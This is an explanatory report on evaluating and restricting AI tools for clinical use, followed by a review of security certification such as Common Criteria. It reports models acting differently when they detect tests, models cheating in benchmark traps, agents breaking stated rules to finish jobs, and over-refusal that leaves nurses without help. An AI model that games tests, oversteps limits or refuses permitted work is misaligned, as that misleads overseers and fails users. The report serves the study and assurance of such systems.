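Models can often distinguish tests from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. In 2025 Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked which came from tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

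Li and colleagues then ran their own study with 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 at telling them apart, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family. The study asked the models directly, so these scores are closer to an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. Writing style also confounds the scores, since which model wrote a real transcript explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed.

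Reading a model's output is not enough to rule this awareness out. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's internal activity distinguished tests from deployment, although nobody had trained it to do so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found the same in six openly available models, with scores above 0.7 on the scale just described, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign of it. A model that mentions tests less often may therefore be no less aware of them. Forkast reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5.

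A model can notice a test and behave no differently, so evaluators need to measure the effect on behaviour separately. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real work, where agents ran into warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially, in one direction if the stated objective was correct and in the other if it was incorrect.

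In peralice's experiment, adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and it used an artificial trap. Anthropic's own figures for the related Mythos 5.2 also suggest that awareness of being tested can affect a model's choices. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that internal signs of this awareness appeared to shape a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but that the company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed.

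More tests cannot correct for a difference between how a model behaves in tests and how it behaves in use. After 30,000 tests, an assessor would know the model's failure rate in tests very precisely, but the rate in use could be several times higher or, as Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest, lower. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Li and colleagues propose that developers publish test-awareness scores beside their safety results, so that readers can discount results from tests that were obvious to the model.

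Making the test more like real use is a better remedy. Souly and colleagues modelled their tests on their own staff's coding work, and the best model they tried could tell the imitation from real work only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models still found the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real work. OpenAI now runs candidate models on realistic conversation contexts before release. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the new rate better than the previous model's record did in 8 of 11 cases. Models suspected a test about as often in the simulation as in real use.

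The letter tool is easier to test fairly than an agent. A hospital can feed it real records through the usual software, which gives the model few signs that it is being tested. Souly and colleagues argue that if test and use involve the same tasks, the tasks themselves should be about equally likely to look like a test in both settings.

### Narrow uses with checkable outputs

Some claims need far less evidence. If people already make many mistakes at a task, a product can be worth using without being very reliable, and showing that it fails at most 1 time in 10 takes only 29 tests with no failures. Strict limits can also be practical to test when other software can check the output.

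Suppose the approved use is only to list the drugs that a patient takes home. A small conventional program compares each drug and dose with the hospital's prescribing record and sends any mismatch to a clinician. A wrong list then goes out only if the model makes an error and the program misses it:

rate of wrong lists = p · m

Here p is the model's error rate and m is the share of its errors that the program misses. Testers can show that the product of p and m is below 1 in 10,000 by showing that each is below 1%. For 95% confidence in both limits together, they need 97.5% confidence in each, which takes 368 tests without a failure instead of the 299 needed for 95%. They would check 368 lists drafted from real records, then plant 368 errors and see whether the program catches them all. That is 736 tests instead of 30,000, and the program can run half of them by itself.

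Unlike the voting schemes of the 1990s, this multiplication does not assume that the model and the program fail independently, because the testers measure m on lists that already contain errors. But the planted errors must resemble the model's real ones. If the prescribing record is out of date, the model and the program may both accept a drug that a doctor has stopped, and a test with planted misspellings and wrong doses would not reveal the error. The check also takes staff time, since a 1% error rate would send about 11 lists a week to clinicians at Groningen's volume.

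The program also helps with requests outside the approved use, because it can reject anything that is not a list of drugs. It cannot check the letter's account of the hospital stay, because there is no database entry to compare it with. Showing that the error rate there is at most 1 in 10,000 would still require clinicians to read about 30,000 letters.

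## Can a general-purpose model be kept to its approved use?

The drug-list checker is a strict limit, but most products rely on weaker ones. Scope adherence is how reliably a system does its approved task and declines requests outside it. Developers and hospitals have seven main ways to improve scope adherence, listed roughly from weakest to strongest. The weaker ones depend on the user or the model to comply, but most of the stronger ones don't.

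| Restriction | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | Use by people who read the rules and follow them | Everything the system can technically do |
| System instructions | Most plainly unrelated requests, if the model is a good one | Disguised requests, and shortcuts that an agent takes |
| Input and output filters | Requests, answers or actions that a separate checker recognises as out of scope | Whatever the checker misses |
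| Limited tools and permissions | Access to other records, websites and software | Any text the model can write |
| Fixed output formats | The wrong kind of answer, such as an essay instead of a drug list | Wrong content in the right format |
| Ordinary software that makes the decision | Decisions by the model | Errors in what the model passes to the software or tells the user |
| A narrower model | Uses that need knowledge the model lacks | Uses that need the same knowledge as the approved one |

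The narrower model is the only option that removes an ability instead of blocking it, but it is also the least developed.

### Terms of use

OpenAI does not want people to use its models to diagnose health conditions or recommend treatments, according to *Do No Harm?* (2026), a study of medical chatbots on the web. Such a rule gives the company grounds to close an account but has little effect on what people ask. Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* describes health care providers' growing use of general models for clinical decisions, and *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes the same trend among the public. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, object that ChatGPT Health has no real safeguards against large-scale use for other purposes.

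Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) explain in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* that the FDA does not regulate most language models because their makers state that the models are not for medical advice. Such a disclaimer may keep a product from being regulated without stopping people from using it for the unapproved purpose.

### Instructions to the model

Weissman and colleagues tested whether instructions could keep a model from acting as a medical device. Under FDA guidance, decision-support software counts as a device if it gives a specific directive about diagnosis or treatment, or if clinicians use it in an emergency. The researchers told GPT-4 and Llama-3 that they were support tools without FDA authorization and must not give such directives. They then asked each model for advice on preventive care, and after that on one of five emergencies: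 cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose. They ran each scenario five times per model.

Both models' final answers on preventive care followed the rule. In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama-3's broke it by suggesting specific diagnoses or treatments. A longer prompt with 48 examples from the FDA's guidance produced the same overall rates. The models date from May and October 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models behave.

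All the advice was clinically appropriate. For an opioid overdose, for instance, GPT-4 recommended calling emergency services and giving naloxone, which is what a bystander should do. A model that followed its instructions perfectly might have been worse for the patient. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) treats even correct out-of-scope advice as a risk to test for, because it can breach regulations or an institution's policies.

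*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test that uses harmless questions. The researchers wrote system instructions for 21 single-purpose assistants, such as a bank helper and a medical appointment scheduler. The instructions listed what each assistant should and should not answer, and gave it a standard reply for everything else. The researchers ran the assistants on 20 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and six closed ones. Each assistant received 50 questions within its purpose, 3,351 unrelated exam questions, and the same exam questions reworded to look like part of its job. The table gives results in English for seven of the models.

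| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Unrelated questions refused | Disguised questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.0% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5 | 99.0% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

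The best models of 2025 were already fairly good at refusing requests outside an approved use. Suppose again that 2% of requests to the letter tool fall outside its approved use. At Claude Opus 4.1's refusal rate for unrelated questions, the tool would answer about one outside request in every 1,000 total requests, which is within the 1 in 500 limit worked out earlier. At Llama-3.3's rate, it would answer about one in every 165. GPT-4o mini, the model in the London letter study, also refused most outside questions, but it refused more than a third of legitimate ones too.

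Lei and colleagues regard a good score as necessary but not sufficient, and they still got leading models to answer a coding question outside an assistant's purpose. Answering one unrelated question can also make a model more likely to answer others. A personnel assistant built on Llama-3.3 normally refused 99.6% of unrelated questions, but only 53.0% after it had answered a disguised one. Assessors therefore need to test whole conversations as well as single questions.

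Two remedies helped, each a line added after the user's message. The first is an instruction to go back to the system instructions, and the second is an instruction to reduce the request to its simplest form before answering. With the first, Llama-3.3 refused 85.4% of disguised questions and still accepted 98.3% of legitimate ones. Its overall score, which combines acceptance and refusal, rose from 54 to 95 out of 100. GPT-5 had less room to improve and rose from 89 to 92.

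The same line made other models accept far fewer legitimate questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance rate fell from 96.7% to 56.6%, and Gemma-3 (27B)'s fell from 73.7% to 37.1%. An instruction that works well with one model may therefore work badly with its replacement, so a supplier who changes the model has to repeat the test.

### Agents and the software that checks them

The 2026 results on instructions mostly concern agents, which can leave their scope through actions as well as answers. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 30 security-testing jobs in which an agent could reach its goal only by breaking a stated rule. In one job, the agent was told to look for a code in a restricted helpdesk ticket without changing any ticket's owner, but it could get the code only by changing an owner. The correct response was to stop and report failure.

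Agents stayed within the rules in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 70.0%, twice the rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6, although it was also better at the jobs. The model that followed the rules most often was one of the two weakest, and it completed only 12.2% of the jobs even with no restrictions. Stating the rules formally worked no better overall than stating them in a casual sentence. Caldwell and colleagues designed the jobs to put agents under maximum pressure, and their automated judge flagged some innocent runs, so violations in ordinary work should be rarer. They advise against relying on the wording of rules instead of technical containment and monitoring.

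Developers can use a separate input filter, instead of the model itself, to decide whether a request belongs to the approved use. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes a filter built by recording the internal activity that in-scope requests produce in a model. The filter then flags requests that produce different activity. The developer can build it without examples of out-of-scope requests.

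An output filter examines what the model proposes to write or do. Several coding agents have one called a permission checker, a second language model that approves or blocks each action so that the user doesn't have to. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on tasks such as deleting old files and restarting services. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of out-of-scope actions and blocked 37% of authorized ones. Codex's approved 93% and blocked 10%, and Qwen Code's approved 80% and blocked 31%.

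The main cause was that nobody had given the checkers the rules. A user might ask an agent to delete old files for certain tickets without saying that it should delete only the user's own files. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the scope, the checkers approved only 8% to 26% of the same out-of-scope actions and blocked 2% or 3% of authorized ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with that sentence in their instructions, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

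Using a stronger model as the checker did not remove the need for clear rules. Replacing the model in Claude Code's checker with Claude Opus 5.5 cut missed actions from 10 in 24 to 1 in 24, but only because the new model refused to give a verdict on the harder cases, and Claude Code blocks any action that gets no verdict. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134.

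Together, the two studies indicate that agents and checkers mostly respect a precise limit when the job can be done within it, but agents often break such a limit when the job can't. A precisely written approved use therefore helps the software as well as the assessor, but an agent also needs an acceptable way to report that it cannot finish the job.

### Limits outside the model

Limits on tools and permissions do not depend on the model's judgement. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, which answers clinicians' questions about patient records at Duke University's hospitals. Its developers did not design it to diagnose or recommend treatment. Each task runs on one patient's record, and Scout keeps no memory between tasks. During a security review, testers tried to extract data across patients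 and failed. The review also found that an early version relied on the hospital's record system to control who could see which patient, instead of enforcing this itself. The team fixed this before the wider launch.

These limits control which data Scout can reach, but users can still ask anything about the record. In 11 months, 2,635 users ran 80,465 tasks with 46,485 different prompts. About 40% of the tasks were summaries, but in another 15% users asked Scout to evaluate or derive something, which is closer to clinical judgement. Duke has a separate approval process for prompts that users save for reuse. By the end of the study, users had run 752 saved prompts, and two had completed approval for the whole health system. Most tasks used prompts that nobody had saved or reused, so approving prompts one by one cannot cover most of what people do with a free-text box.

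A fixed format narrows a model's output. *MedSWFlow* (2026) describes a tool that drafts case plans for hospital social workers. The model writes only within set planning stages and must mark missing information as unknown, and a practitioner reviews every draft. The stages keep the draft in the shape of a case plan, but the ban on diagnosis and medication advice is only an instruction to the model. The format also doesn't prevent the model from entering an invented appointment under "follow-up".

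Ordinary software can also take over the steps where a model's mistakes matter most. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge-summary task in Scout found that the model sometimes misread descriptions of doses and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, so only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical records could spot the errors. Yeh and colleagues told the model to copy medication information word for word and never calculate a dose. They later extended this rule to all of Scout. A stricter design would use ordinary software to copy the text from the record, so that the model never handled it.

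The same principle works for tools that talk to patients. Suppose an assistant helps people who take a blood thinner. The model could ask in everyday language for the latest test result, and a conventional program could look up the dose in a table written by the patient's doctor. Testers could check every entry in the table. The model could still get the number wrong or add its own advice, so the program should ask the patient to confirm the number and write the final message.

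### Removing the ability

A general-purpose model remains general-purpose after further training for one medical task, and *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that its general capabilities conflict with how manufacturers are expected to manage risk under European device law. Researchers have tried two ways of removing capabilities. Unlearning trains a finished model to lose certain knowledge, while data filtering keeps that knowledge out of the training data.

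The effects of filtering last longer than those of unlearning, which researchers have long struggled to make durable. A common test is to retrain the model on the missing subject and see how soon the ability returns. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtered models resisted such retraining for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (pieces of text), more than ten times better than models treated with the best methods applied after training. Filtering may also work better in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which filtering reduced language models' performance on the unwanted subject more as the models grew, though the largest had 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models.

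Filtering out whole documents can remove too much, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) therefore studies filtering individual tokens instead. It also describes making unlearning more thorough through distillation, in which a new model is trained from scratch on the outputs of one that has already unlearned the material. In earlier research, the new model performed as well as one trained only on harmless data.

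These methods are suited to removing a clearly bounded danger, such as knowledge of biological weapons, but much less to keeping a model to an approved use. A letter-writing model needs information about antibiotics to summarise a patient's treatment, and the same information lets it recommend an antibiotic. Filtering medical text out of the training data would ruin the letters, and a model trained on medical text alone could barely write. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. Whoever trains the model decides whether to use these methods, and for the Groningen tool that is OpenAI, not Epic or the hospital.

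### The cost of refusing too much

A system that refuses everything never leaves its scope, so a refusal rate is informative only alongside how often the system does its approved job. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) shows how caution can make a model less useful. It describes a prototype assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on a phone. On 312 clinical cases from Kenya, the model at first deflected 32.7% of questions with answers like "see a doctor", which is little help to a nurse working where doctors are scarce. Rewriting the prompt cut this to 3.2% and doubled the share of key facts that the answers included, from 14% to 28%.

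Along with the gain, potentially harmful answers rose from 12.8% to 15.7%. When Ren tried the prompt on a more talkative model of similar size, the number of answers that an automated judge rated dangerous rose from 4 to 11. Loosening a restriction can therefore be fairly safe with one model and dangerous with another.

Even an accurate filter can block more legitimate requests than out-of-scope ones when most requests are legitimate. Suppose 200 of 10,000 requests fall outside the approved use, and a filter catches 95% of those but wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. It would block 190 out-of-scope requests and 196 legitimate ones. The content filter that blocked clinical prompts at Imperial College Healthcare was an extreme case of wrongful blocking.

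Clinicians whose approved tool refuses too many requests can use a public chatbot, where the hospital sets no limits and keeps no log. The trend that Penn LDI describes suggests that many already have access to one. A strict tool could then have an excellent record while clinicians took their risky questions, and perhaps patients' details, somewhere less safe.

### Enforcing the limits of the letter tool

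Most of the certificate's limits on the discharge-letter tool can be enforced without relying on the model to refuse requests. The clinician should start the tool with a button, and the supplier should set a fixed prompt, so that nobody can type a different request. The tool should read only the selected patient's record and write only to the draft section of the letter. The model should have no other tools, and the Groningen version already has no internet access. Ordinary software can also check the certificate's conditions, for example that the patient is an inpatient of the certified hospital and that the record did not come from elsewhere. If a check fails, the clinician writes the letter without the tool.

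Together, these measures make off-label use difficult and remove most opportunities for deliberate misuse. The hospital's existing logins also restrict who can press the button. Terms of use would add almost no further protection, and a narrower model would add little.

The content of the letter is harder to control. A draft can have the right format and still include a recommendation that no doctor made. Instructing the model to summarise without advising should make this rarer, and assessors can measure how often the instruction fails by checking for such recommendations in the letters they already grade. A program can compare the drugs and doses with the prescribing record, but the hospital depends on the clinician who reviews the draft to check the rest of the text.

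If the tool had a chat box, instructions and filters would have to keep it to its approved use, and the certificate would need to state how often, in testing, it refused requests outside that use and how often it accepted legitimate ones. If it refused all of 300 typical requests outside that use, the rule of three would support a claim that it answers no more than about 1% of such requests.

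## What do IT security certificates cover, and are certified products more secure?

Governments have certified the security of commercial computer products for decades. The United States Department of Defense published its criteria, known as the Orange Book, in the 1980s. In the 1990s, according to Route Fifty's *Under attack*, governments merged these criteria with European and Canadian standards to create Common Criteria. NIAP, which runs the American part of the scheme, says in its brochure *Evaluating Commercial IT Products for National Security Systems* that 31 countries recognise each other's Common Criteria results. American agencies must follow the scheme when they buy commercial security products for national security systems. A Common Criteria certificate covers an exact version and configuration under stated conditions, much like the one drafted earlier for the Groningen letter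 tool, which nobody has yet certified.

### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

Microsoft's Windows 2000 operating system went through the usual steps, which NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) documents:

1. The supplier defines the target of evaluation. Microsoft submitted three editions of Windows 2000, each with Service Pack 3 and one further fix, on a list of named hardware.
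2. The supplier writes a security target, a document that sets out the product's security functions, the evidence that evaluators will examine and the conditions of use. Most suppliers start from a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product. Microsoft used a profile for operating systems written by the National Security Agency (NSA).
3. The supplier chooses an Evaluation Assurance Level, from EAL1 to EAL7, which determines how thoroughly the evaluators examine the product. Microsoft chose EAL4 and added a requirement about how it corrects flaws.
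4. The supplier hires an accredited laboratory. The American contractor SAIC ran Microsoft's automated tests on five configurations, then wrote its own tests, partly for areas that it thought Microsoft had covered poorly.
5. A national scheme checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. NIAP's validators attended meetings, reviewed the test plans and successive drafts, and accepted SAIC's findings.

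The assurance level measures how much analysis and testing the evaluators did, though people easily mistake it for a security score. NIAP warns buyers against judging a product's robustness by the level alone. Most products are in the lower half of the scale. Of 186 validated products that Route Fifty listed, 176 were at EAL2, EAL3 or EAL4.

The Windows 2000 report shows that SAIC ran the product through a large set of tests. This contradicts Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, who told Route Fifty that evaluators at these levels test the paperwork and not the product. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, made a narrower criticism that holds up better. He said that even at the higher levels, evaluators compare the code with its specification but don't have to search it for bugs, so a buyer can trust the specification but not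 the program. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) cites a similar finding that at the highest levels, suppliers must mathematically verify the specification but not the code that implements it.

FIPS 140 is a narrower American standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data, creates keys and signs messages. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and the government's standards institute, NIST, validates the result at one of four levels. The standard fixes the requirements for each level, so a supplier has less freedom than under Common Criteria to decide what the certificate will cover. Many security chips have both certificates, and the American purchasing rule requires both for products that use cryptography.

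### How the conditions decide what a certificate means

In 1995 the NSA gave Windows NT 3.5 a C2 rating, an Orange Book class for systems that identify each user, control access to files and keep a log. Critics soon pointed out that anyone could get around its controls by starting a Windows NT computer from a floppy disk. The NSA replied that no system could earn a C2 rating unless the software and hardware together prevented this. Kenneth Moss, who led Microsoft's certification team, explained in GCN's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995) that the evaluators had tested Windows NT on two Compaq computers with their floppy drives disabled.

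The evaluated machines also had no working network connection, according to Linux Today's *NT scales C2 security heights*, a reposted article from The Register. An office that connected its computers, as most did, was using a configuration that nobody had evaluated. Microsoft's *C2 evaluation and certification for Windows NT* says the company left some components out of the evaluation to save time, not because they would have failed. But the criticism about networks applies only to this early rating. A later evaluation of Windows NT 4.0 covered servers and workstations in six roles, both on a network and alone, according to Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations*.

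For Windows 2000, Microsoft used the NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which had replaced the C2 class. The NSA wrote it for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needs protection from accidents and casual attempts to break in. The agency expressly excluded determined attacks by well-funded attackers. It also limited the profile to networks in which every computer has the same management and follows the same security rules, so the profile doesn't cover a computer that exchanges data with the internet.

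Critics have often cited the phrase about non-hostile users, and the profile supports their reading. The validation report is slightly stricter. It describes a "relatively benign environment" in which everyone is cleared for the information on the system, but it adds that users may try to bypass the controls. The evaluators therefore considered misuse by insiders but not attacks by skilled outsiders. The profile required only EAL3, so by choosing EAL4, Microsoft had the same modest claim examined more thoroughly.

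A supplier can also make an evaluation easier by assuming that some threats don't exist. Janovsky and colleagues describe a certified network camera whose evaluators treated its network connection as always trusted. The certification report states that attackers have no chance of connecting a malicious device to the local network. Attacks over the network are the obvious threat to such a camera, but the certificate gives no assurance about them in a building where that assumption is false.

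### What records of known flaws show

The broadest evidence on outcomes also comes from Janovsky and colleagues. They wrote a program that collects every certificate from the official Common Criteria website, which at the time listed 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates. The program compares each product's maker, name and version with the National Vulnerability Database, a public US register of known security flaws. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the matches by hand and found that 89% were correct.

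The program linked 362 certified products, about 7% of all certificates, to 3,114 vulnerabilities. The true share is probably much higher, because the program found a matching database entry for only 684 products, and more than half of those had at least one known vulnerability.

About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified. The other 41% were already public, but the supplier could have patched the product before the evaluation. The certification documents don't usually show whether it did. In one case, three flaws were public before certification, but the supplier didn't fix them until three years after it.

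If thorough evaluation makes products safer, products with higher assurance levels should have fewer or milder vulnerabilities. Janovsky and colleagues tested this with rank correlations, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means one quantity always falls as the other rises. They left out smart cards, whose makers seldom report flaws to the database. Assurance level had almost no correlation with the number of vulnerabilities (−0.02) and a modest negative correlation with their average severity (−0.28).

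Janovsky and colleagues also examined nine of the requirements that make up the assurance levels, such as how much of the product the tests cover. Seven were associated with fewer vulnerabilities, but only very weakly. Six were associated with lower severity, with correlations between −0.24 and −0.35. The researchers call the relationship with severity strong, but a correlation of −0.28 means that the assurance level accounts for only about 8% of the variation in severity ranks.

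### Flaws that survived evaluation

Three well-known flaws affected chips that are designed mainly to protect secret keys. Anyone who obtains such a key can impersonate its owner, for example by signing documents or logging in to accounts.

| Flaw | Certified product | What an attacker needs | Effort to recover one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA (2017) | Infineon chips, certified up to EAL5+ and under FIPS 140-2 | The public key, which owners share freely | Under 100 years of one processor core's time for a 2048-bit key |
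| TPM-FAIL (2019) | A security chip from STMicroelectronics, certified at EAL4+ and under FIPS 140-2 | Administrator control of the computer that contains the chip | 80 minutes of measurements |
| EUCLEAK (2024) | Infineon chips evaluated at the highest levels | The opened device and measuring equipment | A few minutes with the device, then an hour to a day of computing |

The ROCA flaw was in an Infineon software library that generated keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method. An RSA public key is the product of two large secret prime numbers. The library built its primes according to a pattern, which left far fewer possible primes than there should have been. Nemec, Sys and colleagues discovered the flaw and showed in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017) that an attacker could work out the primes from the public key alone.

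*Reconstructing ROCA* (Bernstein and Lange, 2017) reports that breaking a 1024-bit key takes at most three months on one core, and breaking a 2048-bit key takes roughly a century. Attackers can divide the work, so 1,000 cores would need about five weeks for the longer key. Certified devices had contained the flaw since at least 2012, according to CRoCS's *ROCA*, the discoverers' web page. The evaluators missed it even though the certificates for the affected chips named the faulty version of the library as part of the product, which put it within the evaluation's scope.

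A trusted platform module stores a computer's keys separately from its main software. To sign a message, the module picks a fresh secret number. *TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) found that STMicroelectronics' module finished signing sooner when this number began with many zeros. The researchers timed 40,000 signatures and calculated the key from the 35 fastest. A similar attack on Intel's module worked even over a network.

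This flaw was also within the scope, and the evaluators had specific instructions to look for it. The protection profile for these chips requires resistance to timing attacks. STMicroelectronics supplied a corrected version within four months of learning of the flaw, and Moghimi and colleagues confirmed that their attack no longer worked.

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) reports a related leak in Infineon's chips, including those in the YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in securely. The time taken by one step of the signing calculation depended on a secret number. Infineon multiplied that number by a random one to disguise it, but the random number was too small. Roche could recover the signing key by holding a probe over the chip to pick up its electromagnetic signals.

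The flaw had existed for about 14 years and gone undetected in about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. An attacker has to open the device to exploit it, but the flaw is still within the scope because manufacturers design these chips to protect secret data even when an attacker has physical possession of them.

A fourth case, known as Minerva, probably arose from a false assumption about a certified part. Janovsky and colleagues explain that Atmel's certified library offered two sets of functions for the same calculation. Its documentation described one set as secure and the other as fast, and the fast set had no protection against attackers who measure the chip's behaviour. A smart card maker apparently used the fast functions by mistake. The library worked as its certificate claimed, but the card, which had its own certificate, leaked its keys.

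### Certificates from payment-card scanners

Payment-card certification is cheaper and more automated. Visa, Mastercard and other card companies require every business that handles card data to meet a common security standard. Most online shops show they comply by filling in a questionnaire about their own practices and having an approved company scan their website from outside every three months. Only large merchants need an auditor to visit.

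Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested the scanners by building a fake online shop with 35 planted security flaws. They paid six scanning services, about $250 to $2,995 a year, to certify it. A scan from outside could in principle find 29 of the flaws. The other six concerned how the shop stored passwords and card details, which only the questionnaire covers.

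All six services issued certificates to versions of the shop that still had major flaws, such as sending sensitive information without encryption. None of the approved scanners detected the shop's vulnerability to SQL injection, a common attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. In some cases the scanner found a flaw that should have meant automatic failure, such as a database open to the internet, but the service still certified the shop. Six of the planted flaws were outside the scope of the scan, but the services missed or excused many that were within it.

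Rahaman and colleagues then checked 1,203 real online shops with their own scanner, which made few requests to avoid disrupting them. They found at least one breach of the standard on 94% of the sites, and a breach serious enough to disqualify the shop on 86%. These figures are evidence of poor compliance across the industry, but weaker evidence about certificates, because the study did not establish which shops held one.

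The experiment with planted flaws is more informative than most research on certification because the researchers knew in advance which flaws an evaluator should find. Nobody knows how many flaws an evaluator should find in a real product.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A company that wants a Common Criteria certificate chooses a laboratory and pays its fee. In Route Fifty's article, Shapiro described companies that negotiated with one evaluator and went "down the street" to another if they didn't get what they wanted. International recognition makes this easier, since other countries accept a certificate from a lenient laboratory abroad. Paller said that some foreign laboratories were making a fortune because they were easier than the American ones.

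Janovsky and colleagues also consider this a conflict of interest that encourages laboratories to pass products that should fail. They add that secrecy makes the problem worse, because laboratories keep their methods and results confidential, so nobody outside can repeat an evaluation to check whether it was too lenient. They say Murdoch and colleagues argued in 2012 that a lack of transparency was one reason both Common Criteria and FIPS 140 fell short of their promise.

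The national schemes provide some protection by requiring laboratories to be accredited and having government validators follow their work, as they did for Windows 2000. But the validators mainly review what the laboratory has written, so they may miss a careless search for flaws if the report is tidy.

Incentives explain some of the failures better than others. A scanning service that detects a disqualifying flaw and still certifies the shop is behaving as one would expect of a business that wants to keep its customer. EUCLEAK is harder to explain this way, because the flaw was subtle and skilled laboratories repeatedly missed it over 14 years. The laboratories might well have missed it even if the buyers had paid them instead.

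### The case for evaluation

Evaluators can find flaws before a product reaches the market, but laboratories keep their results confidential, so the public rarely hears of them. Outsiders see only the flaws that evaluators missed, so evaluation may be more useful than it looks. The Windows 2000 report shows a little of this hidden work, in which SAIC's extra tests covered areas that Microsoft's own tests had neglected. Even Shapiro, a severe critic, told Route Fifty that evaluation was "certainly no worse than any other inspection process", though he complained that it cost too much for what it achieved.

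Certification can also set a minimum standard for security. A government that buys only evaluated products gives every supplier a reason to meet the requirements in the profile, including suppliers that would otherwise ignore them. Paller doubted this was worth the money. He would have accepted an evaluation that cost $10,000 and took a few weeks, but thought a company paying millions for one should spend the money on improving its product instead.

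The method works best for narrow products. Roche explains that makers of security chips keep the hardware, software and communication simple so that there is less to attack and evaluators can examine it more easily. The chip stores keys, signs documents and does little else. Evaluators also receive the source code, which Roche did not have. His project took about two years, with long pauses, and depended on finding an open smart card with a similar chip to practise on. He still advises people to keep using their YubiKeys, because logging in without one exposes them to attacks that are far more common.

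ROCA is the best counterexample to this defence. It affected the same kind of simple, thoroughly evaluated chip, yet an attacker needed neither physical access to the device nor special equipment. Flaws are easier to search for in a narrow product, but evaluators can still miss them if they don't check the part that contains them.

### Why the effect of certification is unknown

The correlations in the sec-certs study cannot establish whether certification improves security, because every product in it had a certificate and the study does not show how secure those products would have been without one. The correlations only compare more thorough evaluation with less thorough evaluation, and even that comparison is uncertain. A company that pays for EAL4 may also employ better programmers, in which case its products would have had milder flaws anyway.

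Comparing certified products with uncertified ones would raise similar problems. Companies seek certificates mostly for products they want to sell to governments, and those products differ from the rest. The number of recorded vulnerabilities also depends on how hard people look. A popular operating system may have a long list because thousands of researchers study it, while an obscure product with worse code may have no entries. For smart cards, Janovsky and colleagues found only two distinct vulnerabilities in the database.

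They compared the types of flaw in certified products with those in open-source software and found them similar, with memory errors and poor input checking among the most common. This suggests that certification does not eliminate any particular kind of mistake. The comparison doesn't show whether certified products have fewer mistakes overall, because two groups can have the same mix of flaws but very different totals.

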